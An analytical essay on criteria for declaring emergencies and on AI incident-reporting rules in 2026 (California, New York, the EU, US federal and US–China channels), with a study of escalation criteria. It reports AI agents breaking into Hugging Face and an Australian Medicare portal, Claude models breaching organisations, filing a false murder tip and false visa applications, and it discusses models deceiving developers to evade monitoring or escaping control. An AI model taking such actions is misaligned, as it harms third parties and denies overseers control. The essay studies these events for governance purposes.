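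The repairs had fixed real faults. Engineers who set test clocks forward had watched unrepaired systems fail. Some faults slipped through, including one at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, that miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Sceptics reasonably point out that countries such as Italy and Russia spent far less and suffered few failures, but those countries relied less on computers and could use software that others had already repaired. The comparison suggests that some of the spending was wasteful, but it doesn't show that the danger was imaginary. The test results are better evidence than the quiet New Year because they show what the unrepaired systems would have done.

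The 2009 influenza pandemic is also a poor example of a false alarm. Critics used the count of about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths, which made the response look excessive. Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the pandemic killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. That is still far below the worst fears of April 2009.

A lucky escape can also mislead people, by making a poor decision look sound. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing seven people, hot gas had damaged booster rocket seals on several shuttle flights that landed safely. Managers took the landings as evidence that the damage was tolerable. A health committee could make the same mistake if it declines to declare an emergency and the outbreak then fades. Its decision may have been right, but the good outcome alone can't establish that.

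When a body declares emergencies at a low probability of disaster, a few outcomes provide little evidence of whether its estimates are accurate. Suppose it declares ten emergencies, each at a true probability of 2%. The chance that no disaster follows any of them is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If the true probability were only 0.2%, the chance would be about 98%. Ten false alarms in a row are therefore only 1.2 times as likely if the body has been exaggerating the danger tenfold. The public will probably lose patience long before there are enough outcomes to tell whether it has.

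### A procedure for changing the rule

An authority can protect its criteria from these pressures with four rules about how it changes them.

The authority sets the date of the next review when it publishes the criteria, so that the review doesn't depend on an outcry and is harder to put off if it would be embarrassing. The Regulations required the first review of their own functioning within five years, but later reviews only "periodically".

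A **public change log** records the old text, the new text, the date, the reason and the person responsible for every edit, including edits to summaries and web pages. WHO's 2009 deletion would have caused less trouble if WHO had logged an explanation that the website had never matched the formal definition. The IPC had a partial answer to its critics over Gaza because it could show it had accepted arm measurements since 2019.

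Assessors compare old and new criteria by applying both to the same past events, using only what people knew on the date in question. The sample has to include events that never became global emergencies, such as the 2018 Ebola outbreak in the western Congo. Otherwise a looser rule will always look better, because its false alarms won't be counted. The sample should also include events the drafters did not have in mind, since criteria tend to do well on the events that inspired them, as the World Bank's pandemic insurance did when tested against the West African Ebola epidemic.

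As a rough example, the table below applies the 2009 rule for phase 6, as though that rule had covered every disease, and the 2024 definition of a pandemic emergency.

| Event | Phase 6 rule (2009) | Pandemic emergency (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, 11 June 2009 | Met | Doubtful, as most health systems were coping |
| Ebola in West Africa, 8 August 2014 | Not met, as spread was confined to one WHO region | Arguable, as health systems in three countries were failing |
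| COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | Not met, as there was little sustained spread outside China | Depends on the meaning of "high risk" |
| COVID-19, 11 March 2020 | Met | Met |
| Mpox, 23 July 2022 | Met | Probably not met, as few patients were severely ill |

The newer definition would probably have avoided the argument over a mild pandemic. But careful assessors could have disagreed about whether COVID-19 met it in January, when a declaration could have helped most. COVID-19 clearly met it only in March, when the emergency was already obvious. If negotiators had seen such a table, they might have tried to define "high risk".

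From the first notification of an event until the decision, the authority applies the criteria that were in force when the event began. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic had recorded the change in its log, and the change may have been sensible, but outsiders could not tell whether the company had corrected the standard or adjusted it to what it could achieve in time.

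Strictly freezing the criteria until an emergency ends would be unworkable for polio, because it would block every revision for 12 years. In a long emergency, the authority can instead start using new criteria at the next scheduled renewal and publish the result under both the old and new versions. The polio committee began using the amended Regulations at its October 2025 meeting, 16 months after states adopted them, so nobody could plausibly claim they were written for that decision.

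A harder objection to freezing the criteria between reviews is that it may lock in a rule that is plainly failing. If an epidemic is killing thousands of people but misses the criteria on a technicality, the authority should not wait for the next review. It should declare the emergency under a discretionary power, record that the criteria were not met, and revise them afterwards. This keeps the exception visible and the old criteria available for comparison.

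Nobody can observe the motive for changing a criterion, so these rules separate corrections from self-serving changes by exposing their effects. A correction rests on a reason that would hold whatever the pending decision was, and it usually changes the verdict on several past events, including some the authority would have preferred to leave alone. If a change affects only the current case, in the direction the authority prefers, the authority needs a much stronger argument for it. The astronomers who softened the wording of the Torino scale met this standard fairly well, because they settled the text before Apophis caused alarm. An honest revision can still fail the standard when a new event reveals a real flaw and is the only case affected. The flaw then stays in place until the next review, but the authority can shorten the delay by scheduling an extra review soon after the event ends.

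## Which AI incident triggers exist in late 2026

By late 2026 several governments had told AI developers when to report an incident, but none of their rules included criteria for declaring an emergency in response to one. The table lists the main triggers, including OpenAI's, which depends on what a model can do rather than on an event.

| Instrument | Who reports | To whom | On what event | By when | Must harm have occurred? |
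|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | State Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yes, except for some deception by a model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Much as in California | 72 hours | Much as in California |
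| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities | "Serious incident" | 2 to 15 days | Yes, though a breach of fundamental rights law counts |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | "Serious incident", including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | Not always |
| White House demand of October 2026 | AI developers | Federal authorities | No published definition | Immediately | Unclear |
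| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations training or testing AI agents | Two federal AI centres | "Control incident" or "near-miss" | Voluntary | No |
| US–China channel | Either government | The other government | "Serious incident", undefined | Swiftly | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | OpenAI | The public | A model reaches a level of capability | No fixed deadline | No |

The last column largely determines how many warnings a rule will miss. Suppose a report costs the developer and the authority $200,000 in staff time, and early notice prevents $100 million of harm if the event turns out to be serious. By the cost-loss rule, the developer should report whenever the chance of a serious event exceeds 0.2%. Nearly all such reports would be false alarms, but a rule that requires an injury before reporting would still be far too strict. WHO's notification rule uses the lower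 standard, requiring governments to report events that *may* amount to an international emergency.

### California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It covers "frontier" models, which developers train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

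- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

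The law's definition of catastrophic risk is different from its reporting threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

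These figures matter only for the second and fourth kinds of incident. If a developer loses control of a model and one person breaks an arm as a result, the developer must report it. If thieves copy a model that could help build a biological weapon, and nobody has yet been hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft.

The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents, so a developer that expects an imminent disaster from an event that fits none of the four descriptions has no duty under this rule to warn anyone.

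AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists separate mechanisms that the Office must set up for incident reports and for assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office summaries of their assessments of the risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The Office could therefore learn of a danger before any incident, but the schedule does not depend on how urgent the danger is.

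### New York

Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, was quite different from SB 53 at first. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered events such as a model acting on its own without a user's request, or an escape of its weights, even if nobody had been injured, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

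Later amendments brought New York's law close to California's wording but kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. New York will therefore learn of much the same events sooner than California, but the shorter deadline doesn't help with incidents that don't qualify for reporting. The earlier wording would have produced more reports of harmless events but missed fewer dangerous ones.

### The European Union

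The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties, and both use the same definition of a serious incident. It covers incidents in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because indirect results count, the duties also cover systems that give advice. If a doctor makes a harmful decision because an AI system misread a scan, the fact that a human made the decision doesn't exempt the system's provider from reporting.

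Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. The Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025 to help providers comply, sets deadlines for these reports.

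| Event | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | Not listed separately | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code is much more sensitive than California's law because its five-day category covers a model that copies its own weights to an outside computer, even if nobody is hurt. But the Code is voluntary. Most leading American developers signed at least its safety chapter, while Meta refused. A provider that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55 but can argue about what "undue delay" means.

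In 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July. The duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those duties, and the European Commission's original proposal kept its date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. If the final text did the same, Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 but will have almost no practical effect until December 2027.

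The delay does not affect the EU's reporting duty under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025 and covers the kind of AI most likely to cause an international emergency. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

### The White House demand

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. Days earlier, the largest AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal evaluations and outside audits.

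The Force made its first concrete demand on 10 October. It told developers to report runaway agents to federal authorities at once or face the consequences, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. In its statement to Axios, the Force called reporting incidents and repairing the damage a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that no penalties or means of checking compliance were specified.

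A week later, Clayton made the demand look less binding. In an interview on 17 October, he said recent incidents were why the Force was *considering* mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force's recommendations are due within 120 days of its creation, or by 1 February 2027. Until then, the demand is best understood as political pressure. Companies may well comply, since the government has other ways to make life difficult for them, but they have to guess which incidents to report. A cautious company could send the Force many trivial reports while a less cautious one sends none, without either breaking a published rule.

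A rule that requires developers to report incidents "immediately" also has to define when the reporting period starts. The demand for immediate reporting followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false murder report. TRT Haber wrote that the company had hidden this for more than two months. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Anthropic said that the false report had gone undetected for 72 days. If the deadline runs from discovery, as in California, only TRT Haber's account describes a possible violation. Such a deadline is fair to developers that could not have known about an incident, but it gives careless developers little reason to look for one. A rule could avoid this by also requiring developers to monitor their agents and keep logs.

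### Control incidents and near-misses

The federal agencies NIST (technical standards), NSA (electronic intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity) published much clearer definitions on 16 October in a voluntary document on training and testing AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) sets out the definitions.

An **SI control incident** occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures meant to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The agencies' examples include making unauthorised payments, contacting outsiders and moving physical machinery. An **SI control near-miss** is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

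"Near miss" usually means an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The agencies count some of these events as incidents. An agent that escapes its test environment, for example, has caused a control incident even if it does no damage. A near miss in the agencies' sense might be an agent that found a way out and did not use it. If authorities received reports of both, they could learn about failing controls before anyone was hurt, much as aviation investigators learn from planes that nearly collide.

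The definition's weakness is that it depends on the cause of an event. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the event is not a control incident. TechRadar's article, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, calls this a blind spot. The agencies reasonably want to separate failures of the agent from attacks on it, and other rules already cover many cyberattacks. But in the first hours, investigators may not know whether an agent was following a hidden instruction. WHO's members must assess events even when they don't know the cause, and a rule for AI could similarly require an initial report before the cause is known, with an explanation to follow.

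The document recommends that organisations meet any legal reporting duties and then voluntarily share details with two centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). Companies may hold back because a report can alarm customers and help anyone who sues. The National Law Review's contributors still expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, and the definitions to appear in contracts and insurance forms. If so, companies that ignore the practices could face some consequences even if Congress does nothing.

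NIST is still working on what incident reports should contain. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a NIST workshop where participants warned that agent failures and automated attacks may unfold faster than people can respond. Incidents that fast would be a problem for every deadline in the table. An attack that doubles in size each day would be eight times larger after New York's 72 hours and about 30,000 times larger after California's 15 days.

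### The US–China channel

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on AI dangers in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 went badly because Chinese officials dismissed warnings about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in spring 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

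In September the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News' *Bessent* (2026)). The proposal is the closest that either side has come to publishing a threshold. Trump and Xi's Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), *Before the first AI crisis*), but on 25 September the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel. China's Ministry of Commerce confirmed both, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng are in charge of the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

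In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that each government should be able to warn the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. As of 17 November, neither government had publicly explained which incidents would qualify, who would staff the channel or what the recipient should do with a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

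A shared test would also let each government learn something when the other sends no warning. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and Washington sends no warning. If both sides had agreed that such an event required one, Beijing would have reason to suspect that the break-in was an attack or that Washington had failed to notice it. Without a test, Washington might have thought the event too small to mention. A government also has more reason to avoid sending a warning than a company has to avoid reporting to its own regulator, because the warning reveals a weakness to a rival. Each side therefore has reason to read a vague phrase such as "serious incident" narrowly.

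Neither the US nor the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November contains a rule about when to send a warning. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

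The US and Chinese governments scheduled the next session of their AI dialogue for 27 November to discuss the details of cooperation, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear what that session produced. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)).

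### Thresholds that a model can cross before any incident

Some triggers depend on a model's abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for each kind of danger it tracks. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

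On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was at this level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it designated Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers but restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

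The two steps resemble an asteroid warning and its confirmation. OpenAI took precautions while the evidence was incomplete, which makes sense when a pause does little harm compared with the possible damage. But IAWN published a probability and said what would change its assessment. "Cannot rule out" could describe a 1% chance or a 60% chance, and a body that requires strict enough proof could never rule anything out.

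A capability threshold gives earlier warning than an incident report, because a model must be capable of an action before it takes it. It can also seem to give a false alarm, since a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody ever misuses. It misses accidents involving models below the threshold. A weaker model with access to a hospital's systems can do serious damage through an ordinary mistake. Test results can also be ambiguous, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge to pause.

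The main problem with OpenAI's threshold is that the company writes the criterion, runs many of the tests and stands to lose from a positive result. The 2025 version of the framework called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI's own judgment of what was adequate determined how long a halt would last. California's law gives outsiders some power over the company by requiring large developers to publish such a framework, comply with it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The state can fine developers that don't follow their frameworks, but it can't fine them for having weak rules.

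The EU also has a threshold that does not depend on an incident. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. Outsiders can check this figure more easily than a judgement about hacking ability, but it is a poor measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

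### Notification without declaration

Under WHO's rules, a government's report of an outbreak can start a process that ends in a declaration. The AI rules provide for reporting but not for a declaration. California's SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and requires it to publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. But the law does not specify when a report is serious enough for the state to warn the public.

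California's governor could still proclaim a state of emergency under an older law, which covers conditions of extreme peril and lists cyberterrorism as an example. That law gives the governor wide powers, but it has no criteria specific to AI, and a critical safety incident does not automatically qualify. A president who wanted to act on a report to the Super Intelligence Force would also have to rely on general emergency powers.

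The EU's rules go furthest in requiring someone to act. Under Article 73, a national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report and inform the Commission immediately of any serious incident. For general-purpose models, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then investigate, ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine a provider that refuses.

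A qualified alert is the closest thing in these rules to a provisional warning. Scientists who do not work for the developer can issue one before anyone is hurt. But it goes to the AI Office rather than the public, triggers no fixed response, and has no force outside the EU. If American developers, European scientists and Chinese officials all reported the same dangerous event through their own channels, no international body would be responsible for combining the reports and deciding whether they amounted to an emergency.

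## Testing AI triggers on incidents that have happened

No government has adopted a test for when an AI incident needs an international response, but researchers have drafted one. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria and applies them to ten real incidents. Most of the researchers worked in the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme. The paper has appeared under two titles, and the longer version, from April 2026, contains the full criteria.

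Under the test, assessors escalate an incident if it requires an international response, issue an alert if other countries need information or the affected country needs help, and discard it otherwise. Escalating an incident does not declare a global emergency, because the framework leaves open who would make that decision and what they would then have to do.

### The eight criteria

The researchers started with 27 candidate questions from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of fields such as finance and health. They dropped questions that assessors could rarely answer in time, such as whether someone intended the harm. Assessors work through the remaining questions in order.

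| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | Discard if it did not |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Every system is, including military ones |
| 3 | Has one of three especially dangerous events happened? | Escalate if so, even without confirmed harm |
| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
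| 5 | Has it caused a recognised type of harm, at level 4 or 5 of a five-level scale? | Escalate if so |
| 6 | Do countries need to work together to contain its spread or respond to it? | Escalate, alert or continue |
| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? | Escalate if so |
| 8 | Was it a near miss that could have reached level 4 or 5, from a weakness that other systems may share? | Alert if so, otherwise discard |

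Criterion 3 lists three events: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment, and a developer's lack of a "confirmed ability" to correct or shut down a system. This criterion works like WHO's list of diseases that governments must report after a single case.

Criterion 4 gives assessors a time limit for linking incidents. The limit is about 30 days if the incidents share a technical component, such as a model, and 60 days if they involve similar uses or users. It is 90 days if different models behave in the same harmful way, because such a pattern takes longer to notice.

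Under criterion 6, confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate. If only one country has been harmed but the harm is spreading across borders, assessors escalate if it is irreversible or if stopping it requires action abroad. Otherwise they issue an alert. They should also ask whether the affected country can cope, but nobody collects that information for AI, whereas for epidemics governments report to WHO each year on 15 capacities.

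Criterion 7 uses D, the share of the damage that nobody can undo, which ranges from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). Assessors estimate D separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, repairing it and restoring society. They use the highest value consistent with the first reports, because playing down an incident too early can mean missing the only chance to act. This helps avoid missed warnings but makes false alarms more likely, since the first reports of a new kind of incident rarely rule much out.

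### Ten incidents

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | 5 |
| Users of xAI's Grok create sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate | 6 |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | 6 |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign with AI-generated content | Escalate | 5 |
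| Websites linked to the same agency contaminate AI training data | Escalate | 5 |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves a database exposed | Alert | 8 |
| A coding agent publishes an attack on a software maintainer | Alert | 8 |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | 1 |
| The Israeli military reportedly selects targets with AI | Discard | 2 |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | 1 |

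The Grok images are an example of an incident that assessors escalated. In January 2026, users of the social network X were creating about 6,700 of these images an hour at the peak, some of them of children. AI had clearly helped cause the harm, and none of the events in criterion 3 had occurred. No single image would have justified an international response, so the assessors combined them under criterion 4. The combined harm reached only level 3, but the assessors escalated under criterion 6 because regulators in 12 jurisdictions had opened investigations, which was strong evidence of harm in more than one country.

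The Moltbook case led to an alert. Security researchers found that outsiders could reach about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software. The company secured the database within hours. The assessors put the actual harm at level 2 or 3, found no earlier pattern and saw no continuing spread. They judged under criterion 8 that a criminal with the tokens could have caused harm at level 4 or 5, and that other agent platforms might have the same weakness. In a variant where criminals used the tokens to make payments, the incident escalated.

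The assessors discarded the ricin case at criterion 1. The accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that he had used AI. If investigators had confirmed that a model helped him make the poison, criterion 3 would have required immediate escalation.

This discard is hard to reconcile with the written criteria, which tell assessors to keep a case open while AI's role is uncertain. The assessors discarded the military case because it was military, which contradicts Criterion 2, since that criterion excludes no field. They estimated the case's severity at level 5, so the criteria as written would have escalated it, and the totals would have been six escalations and two discards.

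The paper also scores some incidents inconsistently. It puts the combined Grok images at level 3 in one place and at level 4 or 5 in another. It puts the harm to chatbot users at level 4 in the results table but below level 4 in the discussion. Gomez and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the scale, which suits tangible damage better than distress or humiliation and makes no adjustment when the victims are children. Separate governments would probably differ more in their scores than one team did within a single paper.

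### Why existing rules miss incidents

Many rules require confirmed harm before escalation. A developer may learn that thieves have copied its model, but it can't see what they do with the copy. The police or doctors who see the harm may never connect it with the theft. The developer is therefore often the only party that can give an early warning, but it also has the least incentive to report. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend working out who can observe each stage of an incident before choosing a trigger. The full study recommends escalating without confirmed harm when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

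Assessing incidents one at a time hides harm that builds up across many small events. California's definition of catastrophic risk counts deaths and damage from a "single incident", so thousands of separate minor harms don't qualify, whatever their total. EU rules for banks do group related computer failures over six months. But grouping is difficult when the evidence arrives late. It took months or years for anyone to link the incidents in the Russian campaign. By then the framework's time limits had passed, and the framework has no way to reopen a case. Three of the four incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors made the connection.

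Legal terms can be impossible to apply quickly. The EU's AI Act counts an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident. A court can take months to settle whether one has occurred, but a developer has only days to decide. Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators agree on measurable substitutes in advance. The EU's banking rules already use some, such as whether a failure affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours. A numerical substitute can miss a grave violation against a few people, so it works better as an addition to the legal test than as a replacement.

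The shorter version of the paper adds a fourth cause: rules written for events can't handle standing conditions. A standing condition is continuing harm spread over many people, with no single event that marks its start. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations and mild potential in about one in 50 to 70. Both companies measured warning signs, not confirmed injuries, and their figures don't establish that a chatbot caused the problem.

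A trigger written for events works poorly with figures like these. It may never go off, because no distinct event happens on any given day, or it may go off once and stay on, because a chatbot with users around the world always meets a test of cross-border spread.

### Monitoring for abnormal change

The proposed remedy is to monitor harm from AI the way banks monitor fraud. Banks lose money to fraud every day, so they compare their losses with an agreed baseline and raise an alarm when losses leave the normal range. AI developers would first need to agree on definitions of the harm, then measure it continuously, and only then set a limit. At present, OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping but different things and publish studies only occasionally.

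Suppose a developer checks a random sample of one million users every week, and 0.07% of them normally show warning signs. The weekly count would average 700 people, with a standard deviation of about 26 from chance alone. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average, at about 780 people, would go off by chance about once in 14 years. If 20 developers each tracked five such measures, one of the 100 alarms would go off by chance about every seven weeks, which is manageable.

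Changes in measurement are a bigger source of false alarms. If an update to the developer's detection software made it flag 15% more people, the count would rise to 805 and set off the alarm without any change in users' health. Developers would therefore have to run the old and new versions side by side for a while.

The method can also miss serious harm. A rate that grows by 2% a month rises by 27% in a year without exceeding a limit of 10% a month. Gomez and colleagues would also count sustained increases over a longer period, which solves this problem if the baseline stays fixed. A constant rate would not exceed the limit either, even if the number of users doubled and twice as many people were at risk.

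The hardest part is agreeing on the baseline, because setting one means accepting some harm as normal. Each developer now makes that choice implicitly for its own product, and nobody outside the companies has agreed that half a million people a week is tolerable.

### What ten cases cannot show

The researchers chose the ten incidents to cover many kinds of danger and to include awkward cases, then tested their own criteria on them. Two overlap because the contamination of training data was part of the Russian campaign. No independent panel decided beforehand which incidents deserved an international response, so nobody can calculate a hit rate. The researchers accept that other assessors might answer differently, and they suggest exercises with governments and developers.

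The study offers even less evidence on false alarms. All three discarded incidents were discarded at criterion 1 or 2. Every incident that reached the questions about harm ended in an alert or escalation, so the test doesn't show that those questions can filter out minor cases.

There is reason to doubt that they can, because Criterion 6 escalates any confirmed harm in two countries and sets no minimum. A chatbot error that cost two people in different countries a few dollars each would qualify. If the Moltbook exposure harmed people's privacy, as the assessors found, one affected user in a second country should have been enough to escalate it. The assessors sensibly didn't apply the rule that literally, but it needs rewriting so that they don't have to ignore its wording.

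A better test would include many ordinary incidents that plainly need no international response. If assessors ran 59 of them through the criteria and escalated none, they could be 95% confident that the false alarm rate for such incidents was below about 5%. If they wrongly escalated even one, they could use it to see which question to tighten.

### How long people waited to hear in 2026

A trigger can't work until somebody notices the event. In several incidents disclosed in 2026, developers took weeks or months to do so.

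| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face had already found the attack | 16 July by Hugging Face; late July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
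| Claude models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Probably July | Unclear | 30 July |
| Claude sends police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Claude submits 20 false visa applications | 19 in August 2025, one in May 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

Hugging Face announced an attack on its systems four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. METR later reported that about 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic began searching old test records in July and disclosed its three breaches at the end of the month.

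The Medicare portal holds statistics on Australia's public health insurance. An OpenAI agent looking up medical spending gained access to non-public files there and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. OpenAI and the government said they had no evidence that it reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public and criticised the delay (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

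OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents showing that OpenAI staff had noted the activity by 12 August, so about 55 of those days passed before discovery and 29 after it. According to a Bot Mutiny blog post, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation first, and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

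The warning then moved slowly through the government. OpenAI had emailed a public mailbox, which staff read the next day. Australia's cyber security centre heard on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard only after nine days. Each WHO member state avoids this problem by naming an office to handle urgent health reports. A deadline for AI incidents would be more useful if governments did the same.

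The Philadelphia police learned that the tip was false 81 days after it was sent. Most of that time passed before Anthropic found the tip, and the company told the police nine days after finding it, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). The website's spam filter had stopped the tip before detectives saw it.

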